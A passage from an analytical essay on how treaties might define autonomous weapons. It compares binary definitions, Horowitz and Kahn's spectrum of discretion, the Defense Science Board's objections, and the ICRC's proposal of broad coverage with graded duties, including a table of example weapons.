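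Lundgren and Wood also criticise the text that governments agreed in Geneva, which covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. They point out that a weapon designed only to destroy objects can meet this description, since debris from its target can fall on a town. They would call a weapon lethal only if its designers meant it to be. The Geneva group had good reason to reject tests based on design, since soldiers often use weapons in ways their designers didn't intend. But the point about debris is also fair, and it may matter if states later set strict duties for "lethal" weapons.

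### "How autonomous is it?"

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to advise the Pentagon on emerging capabilities, argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. Their October 2026 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, describes autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and the choices people make when they use it.

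They argue partly from history. An inventor built a light-chasing "electric dog" in 1916 and promised that the idea would guide torpedoes. In Vietnam, people picked the targets and American bombs steered themselves onto bridges. By the 1980s, the Patriot and the Phalanx could detect and fire at threats faster than any human. If machines have taken over the work gradually for a century, any point chosen as the start of autonomous weapons will look arbitrary.

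Horowitz and Kahn also think the binary causes practical problems. People use the same term for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They say the public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026 was partly about the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", as the company's chief executive defined them, and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems".

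The weapon's "degree of discretion" in selecting and engaging targets varies along their spectrum. The idea is helpful because people can often describe this discretion concretely. A drone with orders to hit one particular tank has no choice of target. One with orders to hit any tank within 5 square kilometres over the next 6 minutes has some, and one that may search 50 square kilometres for 2 hours has far more. Multiplying area by time gives 0.5 square-kilometre hours for the second drone and 100 for the third, which is 200 times as much. The ICRC similarly wrote in 2016 that loitering munitions have more freedom in time and space than most missiles and "therefore greater autonomy".

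But discretion has several parts, and they can't be measured in the same unit. It is hard to say whether a drone that may attack any vehicle in one square kilometre has more discretion than one that may attack only tanks in a hundred square kilometres. Discretion also mainly measures what people leave the machine to decide, and we can learn little from it about how well the machine will decide. The Bakhmut drones had enormous discretion in this sense. Horowitz and Kahn could reply that technology is the other half of their spectrum, but then they need a way to combine the halves, just as ALFUS does.

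### Objections to measuring autonomy

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board rejected levels of autonomy in 2012. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the board thought that trying to define them wasted effort and fed people's fears of machines with unlimited autonomy. It argued that levels draw attention away from the fact that these systems are all "joint human-machine cognitive systems", which people supervise to some degree. A level describes the machine, but the performance that matters comes from the machine and its crew together. For example, describing only the computer or only the people couldn't explain the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

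This is a strong objection to a single ladder of levels, and it applies to Lundgren and Wood's n, but it is much weaker against the functional approach. The board itself wanted designers to decide explicitly which functions to give to the person and which to the computer, and to let the division vary over a mission, which is close to the table of Monday's and Tuesday's functions.

Verification is a bigger problem for any rule that depends on scores. Suppose a treaty covered weapons that average at least 7 on the three ALFUS axes. Tuesday's drone, which scores 7.3, would be covered. If its manufacturer persuaded assessors that it could handle surroundings of difficulty 5 rather than 7, its average would fall to 6.7 and it would be exempt. Foreign inspectors would struggle to disprove this, because the test results would probably be secret and an update could change the software the next day.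 The manufacturer could also make the claim true by removing a safety check that helped the drone in cluttered places.

Independence is hard to verify too. Inspectors who examine a captured drone may find an antenna and an approval mode, but that doesn't prove anyone used them on a particular mission. Mission logs would help if the military kept them and was willing to share them.

Treaties also need a boundary. A government has to know before it buys a weapon whether the treaty covers it, and other governments have to be able to say that it broke the rules. "Fairly autonomous" doesn't help much with either. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that autonomy is a spectrum. Speed is a spectrum too, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed in the same unit with instruments that people mostly trust, and autonomy has no such unit.

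### Broad coverage with graded duties

Supporters of combined definitions can reply that a treaty doesn't have to use the same test to decide which weapons it covers and which duties apply to them. It could use a broad yes-or-no definition for coverage, then impose different duties depending on a weapon's features, without anyone having to compute an overall score.

The ICRC proposed this structure in 2025. Its definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The ICRC would ban those whose users can't understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do, as well as those that target people. It would limit the targets, area, duration and number of engagements of the rest, and allow their use only where no civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene as far as feasible. Where this wasn't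 feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

| Weapon | Covered? | Main consequence under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's drone | No, because a person selects each target | No new duties |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Limits on use, with a human supervisor |
| Harpy | Yes | Limits on use, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation if nobody can intervene |
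| Friday's drone, which learns in flight | Yes | Banned as unpredictable |
| Bakhmut drones | Yes | Banned because they target people |

The human part of the definition determines whether the proposal covers a weapon, and facts about both the machine and its users determine how tightly the weapon is limited. A weapon that copes badly with its surroundings could fall outside a technical definition. Under this proposal, poor ability doesn't exempt a weapon and should lead to tighter limits. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* similarly argues that people need more direct control as the task and the environment become more complex.

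Arms treaties have used several features without adding them up. The ICRC notes that the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Inspectors can count submunitions and look for these mechanisms. Mines are an even closer comparison, because anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines both explode without a human decision at the time, but most states have banned only the anti-personnel kind.

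The reply works well for the boundary, but verification remains a problem. Someone still has to decide whether users can predict a weapon's effects with what the ICRC calls "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is a matter of degree. The ICRC says weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. A drone whose software keeps changing in flight seems a clear case, but one with a learned classifier that engineers froze and then tested for a year over the same desert is much less clear. Governments would probably argue about it as they now argue about the word "autonomous".

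Graded duties also give militaries a reason to try to qualify for the lighter ones, as the Pentagon's exemption for some supervised weapons already does. Treaty drafters could make this harder to exploit by basing the lighter duties on a crew's results in exercises instead of on whether the weapon has an abort button. States would then have to show those results to outsiders, which few militaries have wanted to do.
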